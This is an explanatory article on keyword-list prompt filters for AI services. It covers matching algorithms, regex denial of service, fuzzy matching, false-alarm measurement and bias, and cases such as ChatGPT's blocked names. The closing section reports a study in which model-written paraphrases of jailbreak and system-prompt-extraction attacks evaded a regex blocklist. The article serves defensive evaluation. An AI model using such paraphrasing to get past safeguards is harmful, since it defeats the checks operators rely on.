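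When the filter loads the list, it calculates a number from each entry and stores the entry in the slot with that number. To check a word from the prompt, it does the same calculation and looks only in the resulting slot. Different strings occasionally share a slot, so the filter also compares the letters before reporting a match.

Matching phrases takes more lookups. AWS accepts entries of up to three words, and a filter with that limit can look up each word, each pair of neighbouring words and each run of three. A 500-word prompt has 500 words, 499 pairs and 498 runs of three, which makes 1,497 lookups. The total is the same whether the list has five entries or 10,000, though a longer list takes up more memory.

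Longer phrases require more lookups. If entries could have up to ten words, the same prompt would need 4,955, which is still very little work for a computer.

A hash table can't find "rye" inside "fryer", which prevents a false alarm, but every plural needs its own entry.

### The Aho–Corasick algorithm

In 1975, Alfred Aho and Margaret Corasick published an algorithm that finds every list entry in one pass through the text, without splitting it into words. It builds a tree from the entries, adds links between the branches, and then scans the text.

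Suppose the list has the four entries "spa", "pan", "an" and "and", and the text is "spandex".

The program builds the tree from an empty starting point, adding a branch for each entry one letter at a time. Entries that begin with the same letters share the start of a branch, so "and" only adds a "d" to the branch for "an". The four entries have 11 letters in total, but the tree has only nine points besides the start. The program marks each point where an entry ends.

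The program follows a failure link when no entry continues with the next letter. Suppose it has read "spa" and the next letter is "n". No entry begins with "span", but "pan" is an entry, and the program has already read "pa". The failure link therefore takes it from "spa" to "pa" instead of back to the start. Each point's link leads to the longest ending of its letters that also begins an entry, or to the start if there is no such ending.

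The program sets the links for the shortest strings first and uses them to find the rest. For example, "sp" links to "p", and "p" has a branch for "a", so "spa" links to "pa".

| Point in the tree | Failure link | Entries to report |
|---|---|---|
| s | start | |
| sp | p | |
| spa | pa | spa |
| p | start | |
| pa | a | |
| pan | an | pan, an |
| a | start | |
| an | start | an |
| and | start | and |

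The program reports two entries at "pan" because its failure link leads to "an", which is also an entry.

**Scan the text once.** The program reads "spandex" from left to right and never goes back to an earlier letter.

| Letter | Movement in the tree | Entries found |
|---|---|---|
| s | start to "s" | |
| p | "s" to "sp" | |
| a | "sp" to "spa" | spa |
| n | "spa" has no branch for "n", so follow the link to "pa", then move to "pan" | pan, an |
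| d | "pan" has no branch for "d", so follow the link to "an", then move to "and" | and |
| e | "and" has no branch for "e", so follow the link to the start and stay there | |
| x | stay at the start | |

The scan finds all four entries inside "spandex", though none of them is a separate word. A filter meant to match only whole words can check the characters on either side of each match, and here it would discard all four.

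The running time is proportional to the sum of the length of the text, the total length of the entries, and the number of matches. The scan stays fast because the program can't follow more failure links than it has read letters. Each letter takes it at most one step further from the start, and each failure link brings it back at least one step.

Suppose a provider has 10,000 entries averaging eight letters, and a 500-word prompt has 3,000 characters. The provider builds the tree from 80,000 letters once, when it loads the list. After that, searching a prompt of this length takes at most 6,000 moves, apart from reporting the matches. Searching for each entry separately would mean checking about 3,000 positions per entry, or 30 million in all.

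The simple search can still be fast enough. PromptGate scans for each entry in turn and gives a time of about 10 microseconds for a list of 100 words. If the time grows in proportion to the list, 10,000 entries would take about a millisecond, which nobody would notice when the answer itself takes several seconds. At 1,000 prompts a second, though, the check would keep one processor core busy all the time. A large public service has good reason to use Aho–Corasick, but Tarnwell can search for its handful of entries one by one.

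### Regular expressions that take too long

Neither method handles regular expressions directly, so the filter usually passes those to a separate program called an engine. A badly written pattern can keep some engines running for hours.

Suppose Tarnwell's serial numbers consist of groups of digits, with or without hyphens between them, followed by the letter K. An engineer writes the pattern `(\d+-?)+K`, which matches one or more groups, each made of one or more digits and an optional hyphen, followed by a K. It works well in every test with a real serial number. Then somebody in the warehouse pastes in a 30-digit parcel-tracking number with no K after it.

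Many engines backtrack. When an attempt fails, the engine returns to its last choice and tries another option. In this pattern the hyphen is optional, so the engine can treat the 30 digits as one group, as a group of 29 and a group of one, or as any other division. A group can either end or continue at each of the 29 gaps between digits, which gives 2²⁹ divisions, or about 537 million.

None of them produces a match, because there is no K, but a backtracking engine may still try them all. At 10 million attempts a second, that takes about 54 seconds, and every extra digit doubles the time. A 40-digit number would take about 15 hours. Some engines have shortcuts, such as first checking whether the text contains a K, but an engineer shouldn't count on them.

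Each stuck prompt occupies one of the filter's processes for checking prompts. If the filter has eight of these processes, eight stuck prompts will stop it, and nobody can use the model because every prompt has to pass through the filter. Doing this on purpose is a known attack called ReDoS, short for "regular expression denial of service". Limiting prompt length won't prevent it, because 30 characters are enough.

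The engineer could fix the pattern by rewriting it as `\d+(-\d+)*K`. A new group can then begin only after a hyphen, so the engine can't split an unbroken run of digits into several groups. It still tries shorter runs from each starting digit, but that takes only 30 + 29 + … + 1 = 465 attempts.

A safer approach is to use an engine that doesn't backtrack, such as RE2, which Google released in 2010. RE2 reads the text once and keeps track of every place in the pattern that it could have reached. The original pattern can divide ten digits in 512 ways, but they all lead to the same few places, so RE2 doesn't need to follow them separately. For any given pattern, the matching time grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

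Engines of this kind lack some features, such as matching any word typed twice in a row, but few list entries need them. API7 requires regular expressions compatible with Rust, a programming language whose standard regular-expression library also runs in linear time. NVIDIA's guardrail software takes Python patterns, which customers have to write more carefully because Python's built-in engine backtracks. The two patterns in Red Hat's sample are safe because neither has a repeated group with another repetition inside it.

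A time limit protects the service if a bad pattern gets through anyway. A filter could stop any check that takes longer than 50 milliseconds, though it may have to run the check in a separate process to do so. Tarnwell must then decide what to do with the unchecked prompt. It could let the prompt through if the slow entry looks for swearing, and block it if the entry looks for access keys. It should also log which entry ran out of time so that someone can fix the pattern.

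### Edit distance and short words

Approximate matching needs a way to measure how different two words are. The usual measure is edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-letter additions, deletions or replacements that turn one word into the other. "Junper" is one edit from "Juniper" because adding an "i" fixes it.

Comparing two words position by position can overstate how much they differ. "Rye" and "dry" have different letters in all three positions, but their edit distance is only 2, because adding "d" to the front of "rye" and deleting the "e" gives "dry". A program finds the edit distance with a grid.

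| | (nothing) | d | r | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(nothing)** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **r** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **y** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **e** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Each number is the distance between the letters of "rye" down to that row and the letters of "dry" across to that column. For example, the 1 in the row for "y" means that turning "ry" into "dry" takes one edit. The first row and column count letters. For every other cell, if the row and column have the same letter, the program copies the number diagonally above and to the left. Otherwise, it takes the smallest of the numbers above, to the left and diagonally between them, and adds 1. The bottom right cell is the distance between the whole words.

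A tolerance of one edit works well for "Juniper", because hardly any English word apart from "junipers" is that close. It works badly for "Rye", because "bye", "dye", "eye", "lye", "roe" and "rue" are all one edit away. Three letters can form 17,576 strings, and 75 of them (one in 234) differ from "rye" by one replaced letter. Seven letters can form about 8 billion strings, and only 175 of them (one in 46 million) differ from "juniper" by one replaced letter. Real words aren't random strings, but short ones are still much more crowded together than long ones.

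The tolerance should therefore depend on the length of the entry. Tarnwell might allow no edits for words of up to five letters, one for words of six to ten, and two for longer words. Two edits would be too many for "Juniper", because they would turn it into "Jupiter", and prompts about the planet would set off the filter. With a limit of one, the filter misses "Junpier", since swapping two letters counts as two edits. Some versions of the measure count a swap as one edit, which suits typing errors better.

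Guardrails AI's *Ban List* (2024) describes an open-source check for keeping internal code names from leaking. By default, the check allows one edit, whatever the word's length. In its example, the banned word "athena" matches "A T H E N A". The five spaces would count as five edits, so the check probably removes spaces before comparing. If so, it can also match across two words, and a question about bath enamel would trigger the entry for "athena" because "bathenamel" contains it.

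Another way to tolerate typing errors, besides edit distance, is to compare n-grams, which are runs of n neighbouring characters. vLLM Semantic Router's *Keyword Based Routing*, the manual for an open-source program that sends prompts to different models, describes three methods, of which only "ngram" tolerates typing errors. With n set to 3, "juniper" contains "jun", "uni", "nip", "ipe" and "per". The misspelling "junper" shares two of these, "jun" and "per", while "jupiter" shares none, so n-grams distinguish the misspelling from the different word more clearly than edit distance does. But they are of little use for "rye", which has only one run of three letters, so a single typing error can leave nothing in common.

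### One open-source check in detail

Product descriptions often omit the exact rule for a match, so it can be worth reading the code. NVIDIA's *Cosmos Guardrail* lists a keyword check among the safeguards for Cosmos, a family of models that generate video. Users can't switch off these safeguards in NVIDIA's own video-generation software. The check covers the user's prompt and the "upsampled" prompt, a more detailed version that a model writes from it. A second language model then looks for harmful prompts that the keyword check missed.

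NVIDIA (2025) released the code of the keyword check under an open-source licence, and there is a copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The operator supplies three lists: a main blocklist, a list of allowed words, and an "exact match" blocklist. The program then goes through these steps:

1. It rejects an empty prompt and reduces any other prompt to ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation. An entry in Chinese characters therefore has nothing to match.
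2. It runs the prompt through better-profanity, a ready-made word filter that tolerates some variant spellings and replaces anything on the main blocklist with red asterisks. The program puts back any word that is on the allowed list, and blocks the prompt if asterisks remain.
3. It reduces each word to its base form, so that "knives" becomes "knife", and repeats step 2. It treats every word as a noun, so it leaves "grilled" unchanged.
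4. It searches the prompt from step 1 for each entry on the "exact match" list, ignoring capitals and extra spaces. It blocks the prompt if the entry appears as a whole word or phrase. If the entry has at least four characters, a near match is enough.

The "exact match" list also catches near matches. To find them, the program calculates a similarity score by doubling the number of letters that two words share in the same order and dividing by their combined length. An entry of n letters matches if the score is at least (n − 0.5) / n, which is 0.875 for a four-letter entry such as "kill".

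| Word in the prompt | Difference from "kill" | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| skill | One extra letter | 8 / 9 = 0.889 | Blocked |
| ill | One missing letter | 6 / 7 = 0.857 | Passed |
| hill | One different letter | 6 / 8 = 0.75 | Passed |

The same holds for longer entries. One extra letter gives a score of 2n / (2n + 1), which is always just above the threshold, while a missing or different letter always gives a score below it. If "kill" is on the list, the program will refuse to make a video of a carpenter's skill with a chisel, because "skill" is "kill" with one extra letter.

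The setting's name makes its effect hard to predict. The comments in the code describe it as the largest permitted difference in characters, with a default of 0.5. An operator could easily assume that half a character means no difference at all. Raising it to 1 would have a larger effect than an operator might expect, because the program would then accept one missing letter, one different letter or two extra letters.

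Adding "skill" to the allowed list wouldn't help either, because the program checks that list only in steps 2 and 3, and the false alarm comes from step 4. The operator would have to move "kill" to the main blocklist, where the allowed list applies, or raise the minimum length for near matches from four characters to five.

Step 4 is also slow, because the program compares each entry with every word in the prompt. With 1,000 one-word entries and a 500-word prompt, it can compute 500,000 similarity scores. This may be acceptable before a slow job such as making a video, but a chatbot with a large list would need a faster method, such as using a hash table to find exact matches and keeping approximate matching for a few long entries.

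## Measuring and reducing false alarms

Blocking "skill" because it looks like "kill" is a small nuisance in a tool that makes ten videos a day. On a busy public service, even a low false alarm rate blocks many prompts, because harmless prompts vastly outnumber harmful ones.

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 prompts a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its list has a recall of 60% and a false alarm rate of 1%.

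| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 9,990 | 10,590 |
| Passed | 400 | 989,010 | 989,410 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 600 / 10,590, or about 5.7%, so roughly 17 of every 18 flags are false alarms. If reading a flagged prompt takes 30 seconds, reading all 10,590 takes about 88 hours, a full day's work for 11 people.

Adding entries to catch more harmful prompts would improve precision much less than reducing false alarms. Even if the list caught every harmful prompt and raised no new false alarms, precision would rise only to 9.1%, whereas cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 37.5%. For half of all flags to be correct, the list could flag no more than 600 of the 999,000 harmless prompts, or one in 1,665. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the maximum allowed in China's refusal test, it would flag nearly 50,000, though that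 test's questions are harder than ordinary traffic.

### Why harmless prompts match

The Scunthorpe problem, named after AOL's trouble with Scunthorpe, occurs when a filter finds a forbidden string inside a longer, innocent word. For example, "Staatsexamen", the German word for a state examination, contains "sex". In February 2018, Google hastily changed its shopping search to hide weapons, and shoppers could no longer search for Burgundy wine because "Burgundy" contains "gun".

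Masking can make the problem worse by changing the text. In 2001, Yahoo's email filter replaced "eval", a JavaScript command, with "review" to protect users from malicious code. It also replaced those letters inside longer words, so "medieval" became "medireview".

Whole-word matching prevents these mistakes, but not the ones caused by words with several meanings. In 2006, a local council's filter blocked a Manchester man's emails about a planning application because he had called a building an "erection". The software for a palaeontology conference in 2020 blocked the word "bone". The Chinese character for the surname Jiang also means "river", so when China's censors blocked searches for the former leader Jiang Zemin in 2011, people couldn't search for the Yangtze either.

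Quotation causes false alarms even when the word has its usual meaning. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) includes a table of sentences that contain commonly blocked words, taken from a language-model benchmark. One is "He reportedly called her a 'terrorist' when they first met", which reports an insult without endorsing it. Others are plainly hateful, and a word list flags all of them.

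People who need help often have to name the harm. "My ex keeps threatening to kill me" contains the same verb as the threat, and a question about how to report a rape has to mention the rape in some way. A false alarm hurts these users far more than it hurts someone asking for a wine list.

People describing themselves can also trigger false alarms. *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) tested image generators with 161 prompts. The first 14 asked for realistic portraits, and nine of these triggered some form of moderation from at least one model, including portraits of an obese person, a person with severe acne and a person with mental health issues. The generators accepted "an aggressive person" and "a cynical person". This moderation may not have come from a word list, but a list containing "obese" would have the same effect.

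### ChatGPT and David Mayer

In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT couldn't produce the name "David Mayer". At first, the failure looked like a block on prompts. The technology news site 404 Media found that typing the name anywhere in a prompt led to an error message, as did the names of law professors Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley.

But a reply about someone usually repeats the person's name, so a filter on answers would produce the same error. According to a news story in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, ChatGPT began to answer "Who is David Mayer?", then stopped partway and erased what it had written. A prompt filter would have stopped the request before any answer appeared. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributes the errors to a hard-coded filter on the model's output.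 OpenAI said that one of its tools had mistakenly flagged the name and "prevented it from appearing in responses". The filter therefore almost certainly checked answers, though this evidence doesn't rule out a second check on prompts.

The names caused no errors in OpenAI's API, so the filter was part of the ChatGPT application, not the models. OpenAI soon unblocked David Mayer, but Ars Technica listed five other names that still ended conversations.

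The reason for the filter is less certain. One of the five was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery he had actually exposed. Turley had also complained about false claims. Ars Technica concluded that OpenAI had blocked the names to stop ChatGPT from making up more false claims, but the name of Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation, caused no error in a test. OpenAI didn't answer the site's questions about the names. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* called the explanation speculation, and the Ars Technica reporter defended it in the comments.

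A full name is poor evidence of a false claim about one person, because many people can share it. While ChatGPT blocked the name David Mayer, a teacher with a pupil of that name couldn't have used it to sort a class list. If OpenAI had wanted to protect a particular David Mayer, it would have needed some way to distinguish him from the others.

### Medical and political words in image generators

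Image generators have produced clearer cases of prompt filtering. In The Intercept's *AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion* (2023), a reporter asked two of them for a Matisse-style image of pills used in medication abortion. Midjourney displayed a message that the word "abortion" was banned, so it evidently used a list. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 displayed a message that the request might not follow its content policy, which could have come from either a list or a classifier.

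Midjourney wanted to keep its pictures at about a PG-13 level, and many words on its blocklist were anatomical or medical terms that it associated with sex. It blocked "placenta" when a data analyst wanted a picture as a present for a friend who studies the organ. It also blocked "cervix", "fallopian tubes" and "speculum", but accepted "liver", "kidney" and "stethoscope". Bill Howe, a researcher at the University of Washington, told The Intercept that this approach produces "tons of false positives and tons of false negatives".

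Midjourney's list also included political and religious names, such as Xi Jinping and Allah. It would have blocked a user who wanted to illustrate a news article about China's president as well as one who wanted to mock him. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, said in 2023 that he was testing a replacement that wouldn't rely on banned words. The company still blocks some text automatically, according to a copy of its terms stored in July 2026 by ConductAtlas, a site that compares such documents. It doesn't explain how in that clause.

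404 Media's *Et Tu, Bing?* reports that Microsoft's image generator blocked every prompt containing the full name "Julius Caesar" or "Marcus Aurelius", including one for Caesar petting a cat. It accepted prompts with only "Caesar" or "Aurelius". Blocking an exact phrase regardless of context suggests a list, though a classifier that has learned to react to full names could behave the same way.

### Words for identity groups

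GitHub's block on country names in Copilot affected anyone who wrote about those countries. When the listed words describe groups of people, the false alarms mostly affect members of those groups, who have the most reason to use the words. Researchers have measured this effect in lists and classifiers.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied C4, a huge collection of English web pages used to train language models. Its creators had removed every page that contained any word from a public list of "bad" words, originally written to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. The researchers rebuilt the collection without this step, compared the two versions, and found that the list had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages.

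The researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned race or ethnicity. In a small sample the researchers read, 22% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

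They also used a statistical model to estimate which variety of English each page was in.

| Variety of English | Share of pages that the list removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |

These are removal rates, not false alarm rates, because nobody checked how many of the pages were harmless. The model also labelled each page by its vocabulary, so heavy swearing may have made a page more likely to get one label than another. Even so, labelling errors alone would not easily explain a sevenfold difference between the top and bottom rows.

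Web pages are also longer than most prompts, so they are more likely to contain a match. Going by the study's totals, the removed pages averaged about 1,400 words and punctuation marks, and the remaining pages about 430. Pasting a long document into a prompt also makes a false alarm more likely. If each word has a 1-in-100,000 chance of matching an entry by accident, the chance of a false alarm is 0.02% for a 20-word question and about 9.5% for a 10,000-word contract.

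Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024 for *Lost in Moderation* (2025). They used four sets of texts that people had already labelled as hateful or not. The results below come from 50,000 online comments, half of them hateful.

| Classifier | False alarm rate | Share of hateful comments missed |
|---|---|---|
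| Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% |
| Google Natural Language API | 58.4% | 1.8% |

Google's service missed almost no harmful texts because it flagged most of what it received. Of 400 shorter texts about Jewish people, half of them harmless, it flagged 385.

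Hartmann and colleagues tested whether the identity words themselves were responsible by taking sentences that mentioned a minority and replacing only the group's name with that of a majority, such as "white" or "straight". Most minority words raised the hate score, and "gay" raised it especially sharply, by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. But words for Latin Americans often scored slightly lower than "white". OpenAI's classifier showed the least bias overall.

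The researchers then read 928 false alarms. Depending on the service, 6% to 27% were neutral sentences that contained an identity word, and another 6% to 9% were replies that argued against hate speech. The two readers judged 2% to 13% to be hateful after all, so the services had raised slightly fewer false alarms than the original labels indicated.

Replacing a list with a classifier therefore doesn't remove the problem, because a classifier can learn to treat a word much as a list does. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) found that language models used as classifiers had a similar weakness, misjudging gender-queer writers who used reclaimed slurs in a friendly way. A filter that overreacts to words may still miss most hateful posts. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* found that Twitch's AutoMod flagged only 19% of the posts that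 every annotator had labelled hateful, and saw signs that it made very little use of context.

### Testing a list on harmless prompts

Tarnwell can measure its own false alarm rate by running the list on prompts its staff have sent. It should draw them at random from several weeks, because accounts staff write different prompts at the end of the month. Someone then has to judge whether each prompt deserved a flag, preferably before seeing whether the filter flagged it. The sample needs the same protection as the log of flagged prompts.

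The sample should date from before the entry started blocking prompts. Once the filter has blocked a few prompts containing "Juniper", technicians will start writing "the router in the basement" instead. False alarms will then seem to fall, even though the entry is no better.

A random sample will contain few difficult cases, so Tarnwell needs a second set of prompts written to include them. For each entry, somebody can write prompts that use the word in another sense, quote it, ask for help with it or contain it inside a longer word. The types of error that Hartmann and colleagues found would be a good source of ideas for any list with words about people.

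Random prompts and difficult prompts need separate false alarm rates. If the list wrongly flags 2 of 500 random prompts and 30 of 100 difficult ones, the rate is about 0.4% for normal use and 30% for the difficult cases. Combining the sets gives 5.3%, which is too high for normal use and too low for the difficult cases.

Tarnwell should also report results for each entry and each language. Suppose the list flags 20 of 2,000 harmless prompts, a rate of 1%. If 18 of the 20 came from one entry, deleting or repairing that entry would remove most of the false alarms. If 15 came from the 100 prompts in Polish, the rate is 15% for Polish prompts and about 0.3% for the rest.

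New entries should go through the same tests before their log-only trial, which can then reveal harmless uses that nobody thought of testing.

### How many prompts are enough

A test with no false alarms doesn't prove that the false alarm rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

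p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Niloy and Rahaman tested their keyword filter on ten prompts, for which the limit is 25.9%. A filter that wrongly blocks a quarter of all harmless prompts would still pass such a test about once in 18 attempts.

| Harmless prompts tested, with no false alarms | Upper limit on the true rate | False alarms a day at that limit, among 999,000 harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 259,000 |
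| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 29,500 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

A filter can get a perfect result on 300 test prompts and still have a precision of 5.7%, as in the chatbot example. A large public service needs thousands of test prompts, but a few hundred could be enough for Tarnwell, which receives about 1,000 prompts a week.

Medical researchers have the same problem when no patient in a trial suffers a particular side effect. For samples larger than 30, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule of three, a shortcut that divides 3 by the sample size. For 300 prompts, that gives 1%. The paper also advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. For a prompt filter, the equivalent question is whether any of the test prompts could plausibly have matched an entry.

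The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for patients of different ages and genders. If only 20 of Tarnwell's 300 test prompts are in Polish, the false alarm rate for Polish could still be as high as about 14% even with no false alarms among them. Ten versions of the same question also provide less evidence than ten unrelated prompts, because the formula assumes that the prompts are independent.

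A company that wants more certainty can lower the 0.05 in the full formula, which is why *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* favours that formula over the rule of three. To show that the false alarm rate is below 1%, the company needs 299 prompts without a false alarm for 95% confidence, or 459 for 99%.

If the test does find false alarms, the estimated rate should also have a range. Three false alarms in 300 is a rate of 1%, but the true rate could easily be from 0.2% to 2.9%.

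### Repairs and what they miss

Most ways of reducing false alarms also let some harmful prompts through.

| Repair | False alarms it prevents | Harmful prompts it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Word boundaries | "Rye" in "fryer" | Plurals, compounds and file names such as "JuniperLaunch.docx" |
| Exceptions | Known harmless phrases, such as "Juniper router" | Prompts that contain both the exception and the secret |
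| Required context | Words with several meanings | Prompts without the second word |
| Removal of an entry | All those caused by the entry | Prompts that no other entry catches |
| Appeal | None at first, but it corrects them afterwards | Prompts that a reviewer releases by mistake |

**Exceptions** work best when they are narrow. In 2008, a filter on the free wireless network in Whakatāne, New Zealand, blocked searches for the town's name, so the town added it to the filter's permitted words. This was safe because the name rarely means anything else. If a filter blocks "Juniper", an exception for every prompt containing "router" is riskier, because it would also pass "The router's down, so can you email me the Juniper launch plan?" The exception should cancel only matches on the phrase "Juniper router", and the filter should keep checking the rest of the prompt.

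**Required context** can reduce false alarms enough to justify missing some leaks. In Tarnwell's trial, "Juniper" matched 60 prompts, of which 15 should have been flagged. Suppose that also requiring "coffee" or "launch" leaves 15 matches, of which 12 should be flagged. Precision would rise from 25% to 80%, but the entry would miss three leaks that it used to catch. Tarnwell might accept that tradeoff for a product name.

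**Removing** an entry lowers recall less than its match count suggests if other entries catch some of the same harmful prompts. Suppose one entry on the public chatbot's list causes 4,000 of the 9,990 false alarms and catches ten harmful prompts, six of which also match other entries. Deleting it reduces recall from 60% to 59.6% and raises precision from 5.7% to 9%. To find such entries, the company has to record every entry that a prompt matches, not just the first.

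Appeals help only if someone with authority reads them soon. In 2010, Microsoft suspended an Xbox player for saying that he lived in Fort Gay, a real town in West Virginia. He explained, but Microsoft initially upheld the suspension and lifted it only after press coverage and an appeal from the town's mayor. CP Teens UK, a charity for young people with cerebral palsy, lost its Facebook page for a year because a filter flagged "CP" as an abbreviation for child pornography.

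The number of appeals is a poor measure of false alarms, since many people will rephrase the prompt or give up instead. But each appeal identifies an entry that may need repair, and an entry with many successful appeals should go back to log-only mode. Before releasing any repair, Tarnwell should rerun the prompts that the list is supposed to catch, because an empty list would score best on a test that used only harmless prompts.

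## What rewording does to a keyword list

After repairing its list, Tarnwell can rerun old prompts to see whether the list still catches them, but the next person who asks for the same thing will probably use different words. A prompt that says "the coffee machine we launch in spring" instead of "Juniper" gets past the list, and neither normalisation nor approximate matching would catch it.

### More wordings than entries

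The usual argument against keyword lists is that they contain strings, while companies typically want to stop requests, whatever the wording. The same request can be worded in far more ways than a list can hold, so the list will miss most of them.

Research on translation gives some idea of how many ways a sentence can be worded. *HyTER* (Dreyer and Marcu, 2012) describes a tool for recording the correct translations of a sentence in a compact form, and reports that naturally occurring sentences have billions of them. Because choices multiply, a sentence with ten places where the writer can choose among eight options has 8¹⁰ versions, or about 1.07 billion, far more than the 10,000 entries an Azure blocklist can hold.

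A single list entry can cover billions of wordings, because an entry such as "juniper" matches every sentence that contains the word. A large number of wordings defeats a list only if they have no string in common, or if the person writing the list doesn't think of the strings they share.

People who write a keyword list often don't think of the other words a user might choose, even when nobody is trying to avoid a filter. *The vocabulary problem in human-system communication* examined the words that people spontaneously chose for objects in five areas of computing, and found that the choices varied surprisingly widely. King, Lam and Roberts showed in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text* that people perform "exceedingly poorly" at choosing keywords to pick documents out of a large collection. Most researchers who do this seem to think it is easy because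 they search Google every day. A product manager who writes down four words for a banned subject has much the same task.

### Keys, names, themes and intentions

The argument about rewording doesn't apply to fixed strings, such as access keys and card numbers, because they can't be paraphrased. Tarnwell's staff can ask for help with a settings file in many ways, but every version that leaks an access key contains the same 20 characters, because the key wouldn't work if they were changed. Such a string can still arrive in an unusual encoding, which normalisation may undo.

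Code names are a harder case because an employee who avoids writing "Juniper" doesn't reveal the name but may still reveal the coffee machine it refers to.

Themes such as violence have a large vocabulary, and no single word appears in every violent prompt. Intentions are even harder to detect from keywords, because a novelist and a stalker can ask the same question in exactly the same words, and two stalkers may use entirely different nouns.

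Zhang and colleagues' test of their image-prompt filter gives some support for this order. They ran the filter on their own collection of prompts and measured how many it caught in each of the 14 categories. Seven of the results follow.

| Category | Share of prompts that the list caught |
|---|---|
| Logos | 100% |
| Cartoon characters | 100% |
| Political figures | 99.8% |
| Drug crimes | 99.4% |
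| Weapons and conflicts | 89.4% |
| Other disturbing content | 79.4% |
| Other illegal content | 69.2% |

The average for all 14 categories was 92.9%, and the vaguest categories did worst. Drug crimes did almost as well as the names, so a theme with a small, distinctive vocabulary can perform much like a name.

These figures show the list at its best because its entries came from the same prompts. The perfect scores for logos and cartoon characters therefore mean little, and the low scores are more informative. The list missed nearly a third of the prompts in the last category, even though it had 34 entries for that category.

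### "Blood" but not "bleeding"

In an older study, *Distilling Adversarial Prompts from Safety Benchmarks*, Brack, Schramowski and Kersting (2023) compared a list of 800 words banned by Midjourney with more than 4,700 prompts that the list's writers had never seen. People had sent these prompts to an early version of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The researchers wanted prompts for the *Adversarial Nibbler* challenge, a public effort to collect harmless-looking prompts that lead to unsafe pictures.

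The list would have blocked 34% of the prompts. Most of its words were sexual, so it would have blocked sexual prompts at almost four times the rate of hateful ones. It included "blood" but not "bleeding", and it had no words for some subjects that were common in the prompts. About 1,100 of the prompts that passed were at least 50% likely to produce an inappropriate picture, according to two image classifiers.

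The 34% isn't the list's recall, because many of the other prompts may have deserved to pass. The researchers also took their copy of the list from another website, and it may not have matched the one Midjourney was using. Still, the gaps are informative because the service that received these prompts didn't filter them, so its users had no reason to avoid the word "blood", and many of them happened to write something else.

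Reducing words to their base form, as NVIDIA's keyword check does, wouldn't have closed this gap, because "bleeding" reduces to "bleed". Midjourney could have added the word, but it would then have blocked a plumber asking for a diagram of how to bleed a radiator. Words less closely related to a subject usually catch fewer harmful prompts and more harmless ones, so adding more of them eventually loses more precision than the extra recall is worth. Brack and colleagues concluded that ban lists are at best the first step in a larger system.

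### Eight patterns and 300 paraphrases

Deliberate rewording is a more severe test. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) measured its effect on a list of eight regular expressions that match phrases from well-known attacks. The list protected a stub, a small program that stands in for a language model and gives canned replies. If a pattern matched, the stub returned a fixed refusal.

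The list did very well at first. Maiorano ran a fixed set of 17 attacks, including six attempts to make a model break its rules (jailbreaks) and two to extract the application's hidden instructions (the system prompt). With no defences in place, the scanner recorded 12 jailbreak findings, since one attack can produce several, and three leaks of the system prompt. With the list in place, it recorded none of either. But the list's patterns covered mostly the same well-known tricks as the attacks, so the test somewhat favoured the list.

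Maiorano then used a larger set of 60 attack templates. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, wrote five paraphrases of each, with instructions to keep the purpose of the attack, change the wording and avoid the original's trigger words.

| Type of attack | Originals blocked | 95% interval | Paraphrases blocked | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 4 of 20 (20%) | 8–42% | 5 of 100 (5%) | 2–11% |
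| System-prompt leakage | 2 of 8 (25%) | 7–59% | 0 of 40 (0%) | 0–9% |
| Three other types | 0 of 32 (0%) | | 0 of 160 (0%) | |
| All | 6 of 60 (10%) | 5–20% | 5 of 300 (2%) | 1–4% |

The list blocked 10% of the originals and less than 2% of the paraphrases. If rewording made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about 4 of every 1,000 such experiments.

The list also missed 54 of the 60 originals before any rewording. Its patterns targeted only jailbreaks and leakage, but even among the 28 originals of those two types, it missed 22. Rewording lowered its combined recall for the two types from 21% to about 4%, so a list unaffected by rewording would still have caught only 21%. Most of the failure came from attacks that the eight patterns had never covered.

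The experiment was small. The true rate for leakage could be anywhere from 7% to 59% because there were only eight originals. The uncertainty about the paraphrases is probably larger than the intervals in the table show, since five versions of one template aren't independent.

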